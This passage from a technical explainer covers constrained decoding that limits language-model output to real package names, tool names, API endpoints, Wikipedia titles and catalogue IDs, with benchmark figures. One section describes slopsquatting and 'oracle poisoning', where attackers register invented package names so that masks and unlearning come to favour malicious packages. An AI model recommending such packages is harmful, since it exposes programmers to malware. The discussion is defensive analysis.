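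However, the model can't go back and write `protobuf` instead, because `google` is already part of the command. In this small registry it has to continue with `google-auth`, a package for signing in to Google services. The command will run without an error and install a package unrelated to Protocol Buffers. The real PyPI has many more names that begin with `google-`, but none of them is `protobuf`. To prevent this, the mask would have had to forbid `google` at the start, which it couldn't do because `google` is a valid beginning. A later case covers how masking can steer a model towards an unlikely term.

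### The cost in time

Building the automaton for 700,000 names takes 4.4 seconds, which is longer than the models usually needed for a whole answer. PackMonitor therefore builds it once and saves it, and loading the saved copy for each request takes 0.08 seconds. For a list of three million names, building takes 21 seconds and loading takes 0.25 seconds.

PackMonitor made answers take about three to six times as long without the saved copy and 7 to 28% longer with it. With the copy, the added time ranged from 0.06 seconds for Qwen2.5-Coder to 0.58 seconds for CodeLlama, although the paper's introduction gives a maximum of 0.3 seconds. Retrieval and self-checking were slower than PackMonitor for most of the models, and the automaton needs no training. The discussion of the next case, tool names, covers general methods for compiling such rules into masks.

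### What the zero covers

Liu and colleagues tested PackMonitor on five open models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters. Another language model kept writing new programming tasks designed to provoke invented package names, 1,000 for each model tested. Without the mask, between 3.25% and 8.39% of the recommended packages did not exist, compared with none when the mask was on. The design guarantees that zero, so any other result would have indicated a bug.

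The mask does not appear to work by making models recommend fewer packages. With the mask, four of the five models recommended slightly fewer, but CodeLlama recommended about 50% more, 1,514 instead of 1,004. The paper doesn't explain this increase.

Scores on HumanEval were exactly the same with and without PackMonitor. In HumanEval, a model completes short functions, which rarely involves an install command, so the mask probably never switched on. The result shows that the parser does not interfere with ordinary code, but not whether the mask harms answers in which it does switch on. Testing that would require checking whether the packages in those answers suit the task.

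Without the mask, DeepSeek-Coder invented 155 of the 1,847 packages it recommended. With the mask, some of those inventions may have become the right package and others an unrelated one such as `google-auth`, but the study doesn't report how many of each. Both count as successes if the only measure is whether a name exists.

Djire and colleagues tried to measure usefulness directly, though not for PackMonitor. They derived each task from a real package's description, then checked how many of a model's recommendations were either that package or one of the nine with the most similar descriptions. On average, only about 15% were. The measure is strict, since a package with a different description may also work, but the result suggests that small models recommend many packages that exist but don't suit the task.

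PackMonitor also covers only one of the places where a package name can appear. Liu and colleagues tested it on `pip install` commands in chat answers, but not on coding agents or on files such as `requirements.txt`, where programmers list the packages they need. If a model invents the name `quickplot`, the mask can stop it from writing `pip install quickplot`, but the program below the command may still contain `import quickplot`. When that line fails, a programmer may well try to install the missing package by hand.

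### Names that exist and should not be installed

Once an attacker has registered an invented package name, a mask built from the current registry will allow the model to produce it. A lookup will also find the name and no longer count it as invented, so the attack can make the model look more reliable by lowering its measured rate of invention.

Training methods that rely on registry lookups have the same weakness. Adaptive unlearning uses the registry to decide which names to reinforce. If an attacker registers an invented name before training begins, the software classifies it as real, and training makes the model more likely to recommend it. Spracklen and colleagues call this "oracle poisoning". They point out that nothing in the training process would reveal it, and advise using a copy of the registry that somebody has checked for such names.

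Looking up a package can reveal little about whether it is safe to recommend, as two names in Hillah and colleagues' tests show. All six of their models imported `pyzenith` when a prompt asked for it, and four imported `chartcraft`. Both packages exist on PyPI, where `pyzenith` appeared in December 2025 and `chartcraft` in March 2026, but neither entry names an author. Both may be legitimate new projects, and the researchers don't accuse them of anything. Their detector gave each a 30% probability of being a bad recommendation so that a person could review it. That figure is the researchers' own estimate of how suspicious a new package with no named author is, made without data from which to calculate it.

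Raj and Sahu found many more suspicious names that already existed. They gave 300 Python tasks to Llama 3.1 8B, about a third of them designed to provoke invented names, and passed the answers it could not get right to the 70B model. Their software first looked up each package on PyPI. If the package existed, a second program mainly checked whether its entry named a maintainer and linked to GitHub, the website where most open projects keep their code. Over all runs, the software flagged 179 of 823 package mentions. Of these, 89 referred to packages that did not exist, and 90 referred to packages already on PyPI, which a simple lookup would have approved.

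Raj and Sahu conclude that about half of the hallucinated packages already existed on PyPI as "squats or low-quality lookalikes". Their evidence doesn't support so strong a claim, because they did not examine the packages. `pil` accounts for 36 of the 90 mentions, and `PIL` is the correct import name of Pillow, a popular package for editing images. Five other names on their list, including `faiss` and `skimage`, are also import names of well-known projects, and the six names together account for 54 of the 90 mentions. The software had a table for translating import names, but used it only for names missing from PyPI, to prevent attackers from using the table to get malicious packages approved. Since a package called `pil` exists, the software assessed that package instead of Pillow. PyPI also hides the number of maintainers from most users, which made one of the two main signals unreliable.

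Even so, a mask that checks only whether a name exists would not block these names. `import PIL` is correct, but `pip install pil` tries to install whatever somebody has published under that name. A mask built from all the package names on PyPI would allow the command.

### The whole registry or a short list

Liu and colleagues say their guarantee depends on a correct and complete list. Those two requirements can conflict, because a complete copy of PyPI includes whatever attackers have published there. PackMonitor also accepts other lists, so a company could use an allowlist, which contains only the packages it has approved.

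| List behind the mask | Attackers' packages | New legitimate packages |
|---|---|---|
| Current registry | Allowed as soon as they appear | Allowed as soon as they appear |
| Older copy of the registry | Allowed if they appeared before the copy | Blocked until the next update |
| Curated allowlist | Allowed only if a reviewer misses them | Blocked until somebody reviews them |

An older copy of the package list goes out of date quickly. PyPI had 706,618 names when Liu and colleagues ran their experiments and about 857,000 in July 2026, according to Churilov. A mask built from the earlier list would block at least 150,000 of the packages that now exist and still allow any listed package that PyPI had since removed as malware. But it would also block every name that an attacker registered after the copy was made. A company could therefore wait a few months before adding new packages, which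 would give the registry time to find and remove malicious ones.

An allowlist offers better protection against slopsquatting, because registering a name isn't enough to get it onto the list. But someone has to review each package and keep the list up to date, and automatic rules can't easily replace the reviewer. Raj and Sahu acknowledge that their own program would treat many legitimate packages as suspicious for months after publication, because a new project looks much like a fake one. An allowlist also can't help if an attacker takes over an approved package or another package it depends on.

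A shorter list is more likely to leave out the right package. If the model needs `protobuf` and a company's allowlist doesn't include it, PackMonitor's mask will force the model to name a different package, just as a mask would force a wrong heading onto the article about kidney failure. A safer design would let the model end the command with a note that no approved package fits, and let a person decide whether to add one.

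## Tool names: how a constraint is compiled and enforced

PackMonitor's mask covers the package names in one kind of command. AI agents could use a similar mask for something they write all the time, the names of their tools. A tool is a function that the software around a model can run, such as one that searches a calendar or sends an invoice. To use it, the model writes the tool's name and inputs, usually in JSON, a text format for structured data:

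`{"tool": "medical_billing", "arguments": {"patient": 4127}}`

If a model names a tool that doesn't exist, the software has nothing to run. Xu and Bouyarmane (2026) write in *Trie Automata for Constrained Decoding over Large Finite Sets* that an agent may have to choose from 500 to more than 5,000 tools. They asked Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to pick tools from lists of four sizes, 100 times for each size. Without a mask, it named a tool that wasn't on the list 3% of the time with 500 tools, 16% with 1,000, 11% with 2,000 and 2% with 5,000.

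### From a list to a mask

A developer normally puts the allowed names in a schema, a description of the form that the output must take. A rule that a field must equal one of a listed set of strings is called an enumeration constraint, or enum. The standard way to enforce it has four steps:

1. Software writes the enum as a regular expression, a pattern for matching text. For three tools, this could be `medical_billing|medical_coding|medical_records`, where the bar means "or".
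2. It converts the pattern into a finite automaton, with a state for each point that a partly written name can reach.
3. Before the model picks a token, the software checks every token the model knows against the automaton, as PackMonitor does, and masks the ones that can't come next.
4. Once the model has picked a token, the automaton moves to the state that the token leads to, and the software repeats step 3.

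Steps 1 and 2 make up compilation, which the software needs to do only once for each list but which can still take a lot of work. If 2,000 names have 30 characters each and share no beginnings, the automaton has about 60,000 states. A table with an entry for each of the 256 possible byte values in every state then has about 15.4 million entries. The software repeats step 3 for every token of the answer, and with Qwen3-8B it has about 151,000 possible tokens to check each time.

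### Nested output

Tool inputs can be more complicated than a name. JSON objects can be nested to any depth, and every opening brace needs a closing one. A finite automaton can't match braces at unlimited depth because it has a fixed number of states.

A context-free grammar can describe nested output because its rules can refer to themselves. For example, a rule might define a value as a string, a number or an object that contains values. To enforce the grammar, software can use a pushdown automaton, which is a finite automaton with a stack that tracks what is still open. It adds an item to the stack at each opening brace and removes one at each closing brace. The output can end only when the stack is empty.

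Xu and Bouyarmane credit Outlines, Willard and Louf's 2023 system, with establishing the standard method of compiling schemas into finite automata. Geng and colleagues extended the method to context-free grammars the same year, under the name grammar-constrained decoding. XGrammar, a newer engine, sorts the model's tokens into groups in advance, so it has less to check at each step. llguidance, also newer, does very little in advance and builds the parts of the automaton as it needs them, which makes each step slower.

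Grammars are also useful for closed vocabularies with several levels. *GRAMMAR-LLM* (Tuccio, Bulla and colleagues, 2025) uses a restricted type of grammar to make a model choose a category and then one of its subcategories. The restriction keeps processing time proportional to the length of the text.

Context-free grammars can't express some rules. Nagy and colleagues give the example of type safety, which means a program never uses a value in a way its type doesn't allow, such as dividing a word by a number. Their system checks whether the unfinished text can still be completed in a way that follows the rule. If a model has to write a sum of odd numbers with an even total and has written `1+2`, the system forbids `+` as the next token, because that would make 2, an even number, part of the sum. But it allows another `2`, because the sum could still become `1+221`.

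A list of tool names contains no nesting or repetition, so it doesn't need the machinery used to compile a complicated schema, but the general engines use that machinery anyway. Xu and Bouyarmane propose a separate method for enums, called the trie automaton, and leave the rest of the schema to XGrammar.

### One token, several characters

The trie automaton starts from a prefix tree that branches at single characters, but a single token can cross several branches. For example, the token `_bill` takes the model from `medical` past the point where the three tool names separate and well into one of them. The digit-by-digit mask on customs codes worked so badly with Llama because it didn't account for such tokens.

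A name can also be split into tokens in more than one way. A model could write `medical_billing` as `medical`, `_bill`, `ing` or as `med`, `ical`, `_billing`. One solution is to store a single split of each name in the tree instead of its characters, as a system for Wikipedia titles does in the next case. Xu and Bouyarmane keep the tree of characters and accept any sequence of tokens that spells a listed name. Outlines, XGrammar and llguidance also accept every split.

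This freedom could make answers worse, because a model's predictions depend on the tokens, not just the letters they spell. After an unusual split, the model must continue from a series of tokens it has rarely seen. But in 400 test requests, Qwen3-8B wrote the same tokens with both kinds of tree. The tool names in the test consisted of common English words, so the result may not hold for lists of unusual strings.

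### Three medical tools

Xu and Bouyarmane explain their method with three tools, `medical_billing`, `medical_coding` and `medical_records`. The names have 44 characters in total, but they share their first eight, so the tree has only 29 points, or nodes, including the start:

```
medical_
├── billing   (end)
├── coding    (end)
└── records   (end)
```

Suppose the model's vocabulary has only six tokens: `medical`, `_bill`, `_cod`, `_rec`, `ing` and `ords`. The aim is to work out which tokens are allowed at each node before the model writes anything.

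Trying every token at every node is easy with six tokens, but with 60,000 nodes and 32,000 tokens of up to four characters it could take 7.7 billion character checks. Xu and Bouyarmane instead treat the tool names as a text and the tokens as search terms. They use a method that Aho and Corasick published in 1975 for searching bibliographies. It finds every occurrence of many search terms in a single pass.

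The search program reads `medical_billing` one character at a time:

- After the "l" of `medical`, it has found the token `medical`. The token began seven characters earlier, at the start of the tree, so the software adds it to the start's list of allowed tokens.
- The next character is `_`. No token begins with `medical_`, so the program falls back to the longest ending of the text so far that does begin a token. This is `_`, the first character of three tokens.
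- After "b", "i", "l" and "l", it has found `_bill`. This token began five characters earlier, so it goes on the list for the node after `medical`.
- The next "i" doesn't continue `_bill`, so the program falls back to `i`, the beginning of `ing`. Two characters later it has found `ing`, which goes on the list for the node after `medical_bill`.

These fallbacks, called failure links, mean the program never reads a character twice. It saves its position when it reaches the branch after `medical_`, and returns there before reading each of `coding` and `records`, so what it found in `billing` doesn't affect the other branches.

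| Written so far | Allowed next |
|---|---|
| (nothing) | `medical` |
| `medical` | `_bill`, `_cod`, `_rec` |
| `medical_bill` | `ing` |
| `medical_cod` | `ing` |
| `medical_rec` | `ords` |
| any complete name | end token |

While the model writes, the software only has to look up the list for the current node. In this example, the model chooses only once, after `medical`, and the mask determines every other token. A token such as `ings` is not on any list, because no tool name starts with `medical_billings`.

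One tool name can be a prefix of another, as `google-auth` was among the packages. If the tools include `get` and `get_user`, the list of allowed tokens at the node after `get` contains both the end token and tokens such as `_user`, and the choice between them depends on the model's probabilities. Inside a JSON field, the closing quotation mark replaces the end token.

Xu and Bouyarmane prove that their method allows exactly the same text tokens as the standard automaton, so it changes the speed without changing the answers. In the proof, they wrongly state that the tree is always the smallest possible automaton for a list. In their example, `medical_bill` and `medical_cod` both need only `ing` to complete them, so a smaller automaton could continue both from the same state. Merging all the identical endings would reduce the 29 nodes to 24. The result still holds, because the tree and the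 smaller automaton accept the same names.

### Compile time and time per step

Xu and Bouyarmane compared the trie automaton's times with those of XGrammar and llguidance on lists of made-up tool names such as `slack.get_user`, using Qwen3-8B's tokens.

| | Trie automaton | XGrammar | llguidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiling 10 names | 30 ms | 3 ms | 1 ms |
| Compiling 100 names | 31 ms | 15 ms | 1 ms |
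| Compiling 1,000 names | 33 ms | 75 ms | 3 ms |
| Compiling 10,000 names | 40 ms | 239 ms | 24 ms |
| Finding the allowed tokens, per step (1,000 names) | 0.65 µs | 5.8 µs | 85 µs |

The trie automaton compiles faster than XGrammar for lists of more than about 300 names. For 100,000 names, it takes 67 milliseconds and XGrammar takes 2.7 seconds. The trie's compile time hardly grows with the length of the list because most of it is spent building the search program from the model's 151,000 tokens, which doesn't depend on the names. If the software saves that program, a new list usually takes less than 5 milliseconds. llguidance compiles even faster on all the lists in the table, so it may be the better choice for a short list used only once.

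The figures for long lists are less certain. In another of the paper's tests, XGrammar took 1.2 seconds to compile 10,000 names, five times as long as in the table. The paper describes the made-up names as combinations of ten services, ten actions and ten objects, with the service sometimes left out. That allows at most 1,100 different names, so it isn't clear what the lists of 10,000 and 100,000 contained.

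At each step, the trie automaton finds the allowed tokens about nine times as fast as XGrammar. The difference isn't noticeable for a single request, because applying the mask to the model's probabilities takes another 31 microseconds with any of the three engines, and the model takes about 10,000 microseconds to calculate those probabilities.

### Why the server was 29 times as fast

The speed of computing masks matters more on a server that handles many requests together, because the graphics processor calculates the probabilities for all the requests in one pass while the ordinary processor has to work out a separate mask for each. Xu and Bouyarmane tested this with vLLM, a widely used program for running models, and a list of 1,000 tools. With 256 requests at a time, the server completed 219 requests per second with the trie automaton and 7.5 with XGrammar.

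They attribute the difference to the faster algorithm and a simpler path through the server. The trie's masks are ready in advance, so a small add-on to vLLM can apply them. XGrammar's masks go through vLLM's guided decoding pipeline, which compiles the schema for each request, tracks its state and schedules the extra work.

Xu and Bouyarmane don't give an exact split, but their other measurements suggest that nearly all of the gap comes from the serving path. With 128 requests at a time, XGrammar spent 0.78 milliseconds per step computing masks, while the model's own calculation took about 10 milliseconds. Removing the mask work would therefore shorten each step by only about 7%, yet the server with the trie automaton was 22 times as fast with the same number of requests.

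Repeated compilation may explain much of the rest. At 32 requests and above, XGrammar's speed stayed at about 7.5 requests per second, or one every 0.13 seconds. Compiling 1,000 names took 0.08 and 0.25 seconds in the two compilation tests, so a server that recompiled the same list for each request, one after another, would be limited to roughly this speed. If that is what happened, compiling the list once and reusing the result would remove most of the delay, whichever engine the server used.

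Xu and Bouyarmane also calculated all of XGrammar's masks in advance. Looking them up then took exactly as long as with the trie automaton, but preparing them took 6.5 seconds instead of 33 milliseconds, partly because XGrammar isn't designed to precompute masks. So the new algorithm's main advantage is preparing masks quickly, which is most useful when the list of tools changes often.

The server with the trie automaton was even faster than one with no mask, which completed 104 requests per second. The mask made the model stop when the tool name was complete, after an average of 3.2 tokens, compared with 8.7 without the mask.

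### Valid names and correct answers

Faster masks make longer lists practical, but they don't help a model pick the right entry. In a test with 77 categories of questions from bank customers, the small model Qwen3-1.7B without a mask gave a valid category in 6.6% of its answers and the correct one in 4.8%. With the trie automaton, all of its answers were valid and 24.8% were correct. The other three quarters or so were factual hallucinations, meaning valid categories that were wrong for the question.

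Xu and Bouyarmane also tried the full American list of 74,719 diagnosis codes, using the trie automaton and a method that splits a long list into groups. Every answer was a valid code, but none was correct. The model also got none right without a mask.

The mask can also slightly reduce a good model's accuracy. On a test with 150 categories, Gemma 3 12B wrote valid answers 99.6% of the time without the mask, and turning the mask on lowered its accuracy from 87.6% to 83.0%. A later case shows how masking can lead a model to an answer to which it assigns a low probability.

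### What the providers allow

Developers who use a commercial model usually can't install their own engine, so they depend on the provider's. Xu and Bouyarmane say these engines stop working at about 1,000 enum values for OpenAI, 120 for Google and a few hundred for Anthropic. The providers' documentation confirms only the OpenAI figure.

OpenAI's *Structured outputs* limits a schema to 1,000 enum values in total. Any single enum with more than 250 values is also limited to 15,000 characters in total. A single enum of 1,000 names can therefore average at most 15 characters per name, the length of `medical_billing`, and one whose names average 30 characters can hold only 500. OpenAI has raised the limit on enum values at some point, since a thread on its forum is titled *500 Enums Limitation in Structured Output*.

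Google doesn't publish a limit on the number of enum values, so the figure of 120 isn't official, though it may come from somebody's experience. Google Cloud's *Structured output* lists enums with many values among the possible causes of an error and recommends reducing them. On Google's developer forum, a user complained in *Please document allowed schema complexity* that finding an acceptable schema takes a lot of trial and error.

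Anthropic doesn't state a limit on enum values. Xu and Bouyarmane inferred one from Anthropic's 180-second limit on compiling a schema. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* confirms the time limit, but their own measurements don't support the inference, because XGrammar compiled 100,000 names in 2.7 seconds. Anthropic also limits the size of the compiled grammar without saying what the limit is, so a long enum could still fail for that reason.

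Anthropic's limit of 20 "strict" tools per request matters more for an agent with thousands of tools. A strict tool's name and inputs are guaranteed to follow the schema. To work around this limit, a developer could offer a single tool that takes another tool's name as an input, restricted by an enum. The enum would guarantee the name, but the schema for the other tool's inputs would have to be very general.

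Even a guaranteed enum value may not match the list exactly. Anthropic warns that Claude may change the capitalisation, so a schema with "Conversation topic 3" can produce "Conversation Topic 3". Software that requires an exact match would treat the answer as an invented name, and Anthropic advises case-insensitive comparison. With both OpenAI and Anthropic, the output can also break the schema if the model refuses a request for safety reasons or reaches its length limit before finishing.

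If a schema has no suitable answer, the model has to choose an unsuitable one, as with the headings for kidney failure. OpenAI warns that models may hallucinate when the input is unrelated to the schema, and suggests telling the model to return empty values in that case. Google Cloud recommends allowing fields to be left empty for the same reason. For an agent, the enum of tool names could include an entry such as `no_suitable_tool`.

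### Invented web addresses and parameters

A program often calls another company's service directly over the internet instead of through a prepared tool. To do this, it needs a web address and a method, such as GET, which reads data, or POST, which usually sends it. The address and method together are called an endpoint. Each endpoint accepts certain parameters, some required and some optional. Many companies publish a complete list of their endpoints and parameters in a standard format called OpenAPI, so these form a closed vocabulary with several levels.

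*Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations* (Maninger, Chemnitz and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models keep to such lists. It used 24 open models on 395 programming tasks, one for each endpoint of Asana, Google Calendar, Google Sheets and Slack. The model had to choose both the endpoint and the parameters in one version of the test, and only the parameters in the other, where the endpoint was already given.

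They compared two remedies, retrieval and constrained decoding. For retrieval, software searched the OpenAPI file for endpoints that suited the task and added five descriptions to the prompt. These included the right endpoint 95.2% of the time. For constrained decoding, software translated the OpenAPI file into regular expressions that narrow the model's choices in stages. After the model writes POST, the mask allows only addresses that accept POST. After it writes an address, the mask allows only that endpoint's parameters and prevents the model from finishing until it has included all the required ones.

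| Method | Correct, endpoint not given | Correct, endpoint given | Invented endpoints or parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 13% | 26% | 31% of calls with the endpoint not given, 39% with it given |
| Retrieval | 22% | About the same as the model alone | 82% and 60% fewer |
| Constrained decoding | 28% | 57% | None |
| Both | 43% more than constrained decoding alone | 14% fewer than constrained decoding alone | None |

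The averages leave out models that produced no runnable code. Most of the Qwen and Llama models failed this way when they had to choose the endpoint without a mask, but not with one. The 13% and the 28% therefore cover different groups of models. Each model improved with constrained decoding on these tasks. Code Llama 70B, for instance, went from 30% to 50% correct when it had to choose the endpoint. OpenAI's GPT-4o, which Maninger and colleagues could test only without a mask, scored 58%.

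Retrieval helped the models find the right endpoint but also led them to add parameters that the task didn't call for. Asana has an optional parameter, `opt_pretty`, that makes responses easier for people to read. Every Asana endpoint accepts it, so it appeared in all the descriptions in the prompt, and the models often included it. A mask doesn't prevent this because the parameter is valid. That explains why adding retrieval to constrained decoding made the results worse when the endpoint was already given. When the model had to find the endpoint, combining the two produced the best overall score, 67% for DeepSeek-Coder 33B.

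Constrained decoding eliminated invented endpoints, but when the model had to choose the endpoint, 72% of the calls were still incorrect. The share of code that would run fell from 92% to 81%, even though the constraints were meant to ensure correct syntax. Maninger and colleagues suspect that the mask distorts the model's probabilities. When the model passes a variable as a parameter, the mask can check the parameter's name but not the variable's value, which the program calculates elsewhere.

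Without constrained decoding or retrieval, the models did better on 28 tasks taken from real programs on GitHub, where on average 47% of calls were correct when the models had to choose the endpoint. These tasks probably involve endpoints that appear often in training text. Constrained decoding again removed all the invented endpoints and raised average correctness, but 6 of 23 models got worse. Retrieval barely changed correctness.

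Maninger and colleagues recommend constrained decoding for this kind of task without reservation. Their prototype slowed StarCoder2 from about 30 tokens per second to between 7 and 10, but they did not design it for speed, and the engines described above are much faster. A bigger obstacle may be that their regular expressions use lookahead to check for missing parameters. Anthropic doesn't support lookahead, so a developer would have to rewrite the constraints before using them with Claude.

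## Wikipedia titles and product catalogues: lists with millions of items

OpenAI's schemas allow at most 1,000 enum values, but Wikipedia had about six million page titles in 2020. *Autoregressive Entity Retrieval* (De Cao, Izacard and colleagues, 2020) showed that a mask could restrict a model's output to those titles. The paper's system, GENRE, does entity linking, which means finding the page for the person or thing that a name in a text refers to. In the sentence "In 1503, Leonardo began painting the Mona Lisa", the right page for "Leonardo" is *Leonardo da Vinci*.

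Earlier systems stored a list of numbers for every page and looked for the page whose numbers best matched the passage. With 1,024 numbers per page, the lists take up about 24 gigabytes. GENRE instead writes the page's title, which has six tokens on average.

De Cao and colleagues fine-tuned BART, an existing language model, on nine million examples from Wikipedia. Each example paired a passage in which one name was marked with the title of the page that name refers to. For some tests, they then fine-tuned the model further on AIDA, a smaller standard dataset. The model could still write a title that doesn't exist, so they stored all the titles in a prefix tree of about 600 megabytes. Each branch of the tree is a whole token, and each title is split into tokens in one fixed way.

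### Constrained beam search

A program that writes one answer from left to right can't take back a bad first token. Beam search reduces this problem by keeping several unfinished answers, called beams. At each step, it extends every beam with every possible next token, multiplies the probabilities and keeps only the most probable results (ten in GENRE). Constrained beam search considers only the tokens that the prefix tree allows. The search time depends on the number of beams and the length of the titles, so a longer list hardly slows it down.

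Beam search could help with the package name `google-protobuf`, which the mask turned into `google-auth`. Suppose the model gives `google` a probability of 0.6 as the start of the name and gives `protobuf`, the correct name, 0.3. After `google`, it gives `-protobuf` a probability of 0.98 and `-auth` 0.01. The mask blocks `-protobuf`, which leaves `google-auth` with a score of 0.6 × 0.01 = 0.006. The `protobuf` beam still has a score of 0.3, so beam search chooses it.

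This works only if the mask leaves the remaining probabilities unchanged. If it rescaled them to sum to 1, `-auth` would get a probability of 1 as the only valid continuation, and `google-auth` would score twice as high as `protobuf`. De Cao and colleagues tried both versions and found that GENRE did better without rescaling. Google's and LinkedIn's systems, described below, also keep the model's original scores.

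Beam search can still miss the best answer because it only approximates the list of items to which the model gives the highest probabilities (*Speculative Decoding for Semantic-ID-Based Generative Recommendations*, 2026). If the right title begins with a token that isn't among the ten most probable, the software drops that title at the first step. The next case covers methods that sample from such lists without bias.

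### What the constraint added

De Cao and colleagues tested GENRE with and without the mask on two tasks. The first was to identify the page for a name marked in a text. The second was to find relevant pages, and its inputs also included questions and claims to check. The scores are averages on a scale of 0 to 100.

| What GENRE could write | Marked names, six datasets | Relevant pages, 11 datasets |
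|---|---|---|
| Anything | 79.6 | 63.0 |
| Any Wikipedia title | 85.1 | 69.7 |
| A title from a short list of candidates | 88.8 | not tested |

The mask helped on every dataset, but training had already taught the model to write usable titles most of the time. In the second task, nearly half of the total gain came from one dataset, where the score rose from 36.5 to 71.2. The other ten gained about 4 points on average. All the marked names in the first task had a Wikipedia page, so the test doesn't show what happens when no title fits.

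Using titles instead of numbers made a larger difference than the mask. When De Cao and colleagues trained the same model to write a number for each page, its accuracy on another set of marked names fell from 88.8% to 68.5%. The gap was only about 5 points for names that shared no words with the title, so titles help mostly when the model can copy or adapt words from the text.

Other papers soon extended the method. *GenIE* (2021) used it to extract structured facts from text, and *Multilingual Autoregressive Entity Linking*, by De Cao, Wu and colleagues, applied it to names in many languages. *GRAFT* (2026) uses a prefix tree and 50 beams to find scientific papers.

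### From titles to Semantic IDs

Shops and video sites also need a model to choose from millions of items, but the items' titles make poor identifiers. Many are long, and different items can have the same title. Fang, Liu and Saliba (2026) report in *LEGIT* that around a billion menu entries on Uber Eats share only about a hundred million distinct texts. Arbitrary item numbers would be unique, but a model would have to memorise them.

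*Recommender Systems with Generative Retrieval* (Rajput, Mehta and colleagues, 2023) introduced Semantic IDs for recommendations. These are short sequences of learned codes, built so that similar items share their first codes. An existing language model first converts an item's title, price, brand and category into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A small network compresses this list to 32 numbers. The software finds the closest match in a table of 256 typical lists, called a codebook, and the position of that match is the first code. It then subtracts the match from the item's list and looks up the remainder in a second codebook to get the second code, and repeats the process with a third.

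The table shows the procedure on made-up items that have one number each, using only two codebooks. The first codebook contains 10, 50 and 90, and the second contains −4, 0 and 4.

| Item | Number | Closest in first codebook | Remainder | Closest in second codebook | Codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shampoo A | 47 | 50 | −3 | −4 | (2, 1) |
| Shampoo B | 46 | 50 | −4 | −4 | (2, 1) |
| Conditioner | 54 | 50 | 4 | 4 | (2, 3) |
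| Lipstick | 11 | 10 | 1 | 0 | (1, 2) |

The hair products share the first code because their numbers are close together. The two shampoos have the same first two codes, so the software adds a third to tell them apart, which gives (2, 1, 0) and (2, 1, 1). Similar items can still get different first codes. Items at 69 and 71 would, because they lie on either side of 70, the midpoint between 50 and 90.

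Training adjusts the codebooks together with the small network, so that the chosen entries add up to a good approximation of each item. A second model then learns to predict the Semantic ID of a customer's next item from the IDs of earlier ones. What it learns about one shampoo also helps with others that share its first codes, including new ones. Rajput and colleagues found that Semantic IDs worked much better than random codes.

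### IDs for items that don't exist

Three codebooks of 256 entries each allow about 16.8 million combinations, but the Amazon catalogues in these experiments had only 10,000 to 20,000 items each. A model without a mask can therefore combine codes into an ID that matches no item.

A trained model may rarely generate invalid IDs on a small catalogue. *Beyond Semantic IDs* (2026) repeated the experiment with beauty products, and 99.48% of the generated IDs were valid. But the model's recommendations were skewed towards popular items. Its top-100 lists together covered 89% of the most popular quarter of the catalogue and only 14% of the least popular quarter. A mask that allows the whole catalogue wouldn't correct this skew.

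On Uber Eats, only about one in ten billion possible IDs belongs to a real store or item. Fang and colleagues tested a model that writes a page of search results, with 20 stores and several dishes from each. When they removed the prefix tree and kept only the rules for the page's format, the pages looked complete but none of the stores existed. They didn't measure the quality of the recommendations, so it's unclear how well the model had learned the catalogue. A better-trained model might invent fewer stores.

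An ID can also belong to a real item that the site shouldn't show, such as a product that is out of stock or a restaurant that doesn't deliver to the customer. The closed vocabulary is then only the items in the catalogue that suit the request. When Fang and colleagues kept the prefix tree but removed the lists of stores and dishes available to each customer, 99.7% of the stores on the pages couldn't deliver to the customer.

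A site could delete unsuitable items after the model finishes, but those items would already have taken up beams. If 90 of 100 beams lead to products that aren't available in Canada, a Canadian customer gets at most ten results, even if the catalogue contains thousands of suitable ones. In *RoutingTrie*, Fofadiya, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied such filters during generation at Shopify. In a replay of real requests, the share in which the wanted item was among the first 100 results rose from 67.5% to 96.1%, and each request took 1.1 milliseconds longer.

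### Why following pointers is slow

A program usually stores a prefix tree as separate nodes, each with pointers, the memory addresses of the nodes that follow. It has to read one node to locate the next. This suits an ordinary processor, but language models run on accelerators, chips such as graphics processors and Google's TPUs, which are fast when they read neighbouring data in large blocks and do the same operation on all of it. Pointers lead to scattered addresses, and nodes with many branches take longer to process, which delays the work on nodes with few. The software that prepares programs for TPUs also requires the size of each operation in advance.

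STATIC, the Google system in *Vectorizing the Trie*, replaces the pointers with a sparse matrix, a table that stores only its nonzero entries. Each row stands for a node and each column for a possible next code. Each entry gives the node that code leads to.

For example, suppose the allowed IDs are (1, 2, 1), (3, 1, 2) and (3, 1, 3):

| Node | Written so far | Allowed next code and the node it leads to |
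|---|---|---|
| 0 | nothing | 1 → node 1, 3 → node 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 → node 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 → node 4 |
| 3 | 1, 2 | 1 → node 5 |
| 4 | 3, 1 | 2 → node 6, 3 → node 7 |

Nodes 5, 6 and 7 are the complete IDs. The software writes the last column as two long lists and adds a third that shows where each node's part begins:

```
codes:      1 3 2 1 1 2 3
next nodes: 1 2 3 4 5 6 7
starts:     0 2 3 4 5 7
```

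Counting from zero, the entries for nodes 4 and 5 in "starts" are 5 and 7, so node 4's part takes up positions 5 and 6. The software reads codes 2 and 3 there, along with the nodes they lead to, 6 and 7.

To do this for all beams at once, STATIC reads the same number of entries for each beam, enough for the node with the most branches at that level. Nodes at the last level of the example have at most two branches, so STATIC reads two entries for node 3, codes 1 and 2. Node 3 has only one branch, so STATIC discards the second entry. Reading a few unneeded entries is faster on an accelerator than checking how many branches each node has. The first two levels of a real tree have too many branches for this method, so STATIC uses a complete table of allowed pairs for them.

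### Time per step

Google tested STATIC on YouTube, where each video has a Semantic ID of eight codes with 2,048 possible values each. The mask allowed only videos from the previous seven days, about 20 million in total. The model had 3 billion parameters and kept 70 beams for each request.

| Method | Added time per step |
|---|---|
| STATIC | 0.033 ms |
| Binary search of a sorted list, 50 most probable codes only | 1.56 ms |
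| Compressed list that wrongly accepts 2.1% of invalid beginnings | 12.3 ms |
| Prefix tree on an ordinary processor | 31.3 ms |
| Binary search of a sorted list, all codes | 34.1 ms |

A step took about 13 milliseconds without a mask, so STATIC added only 0.25%. The added time grew little with the size of the list, from 0.023 milliseconds for 100,000 items to 0.039 for 100 million. The data for 20 million videos need at most about 1.5 gigabytes, and every chip keeps its own copy.

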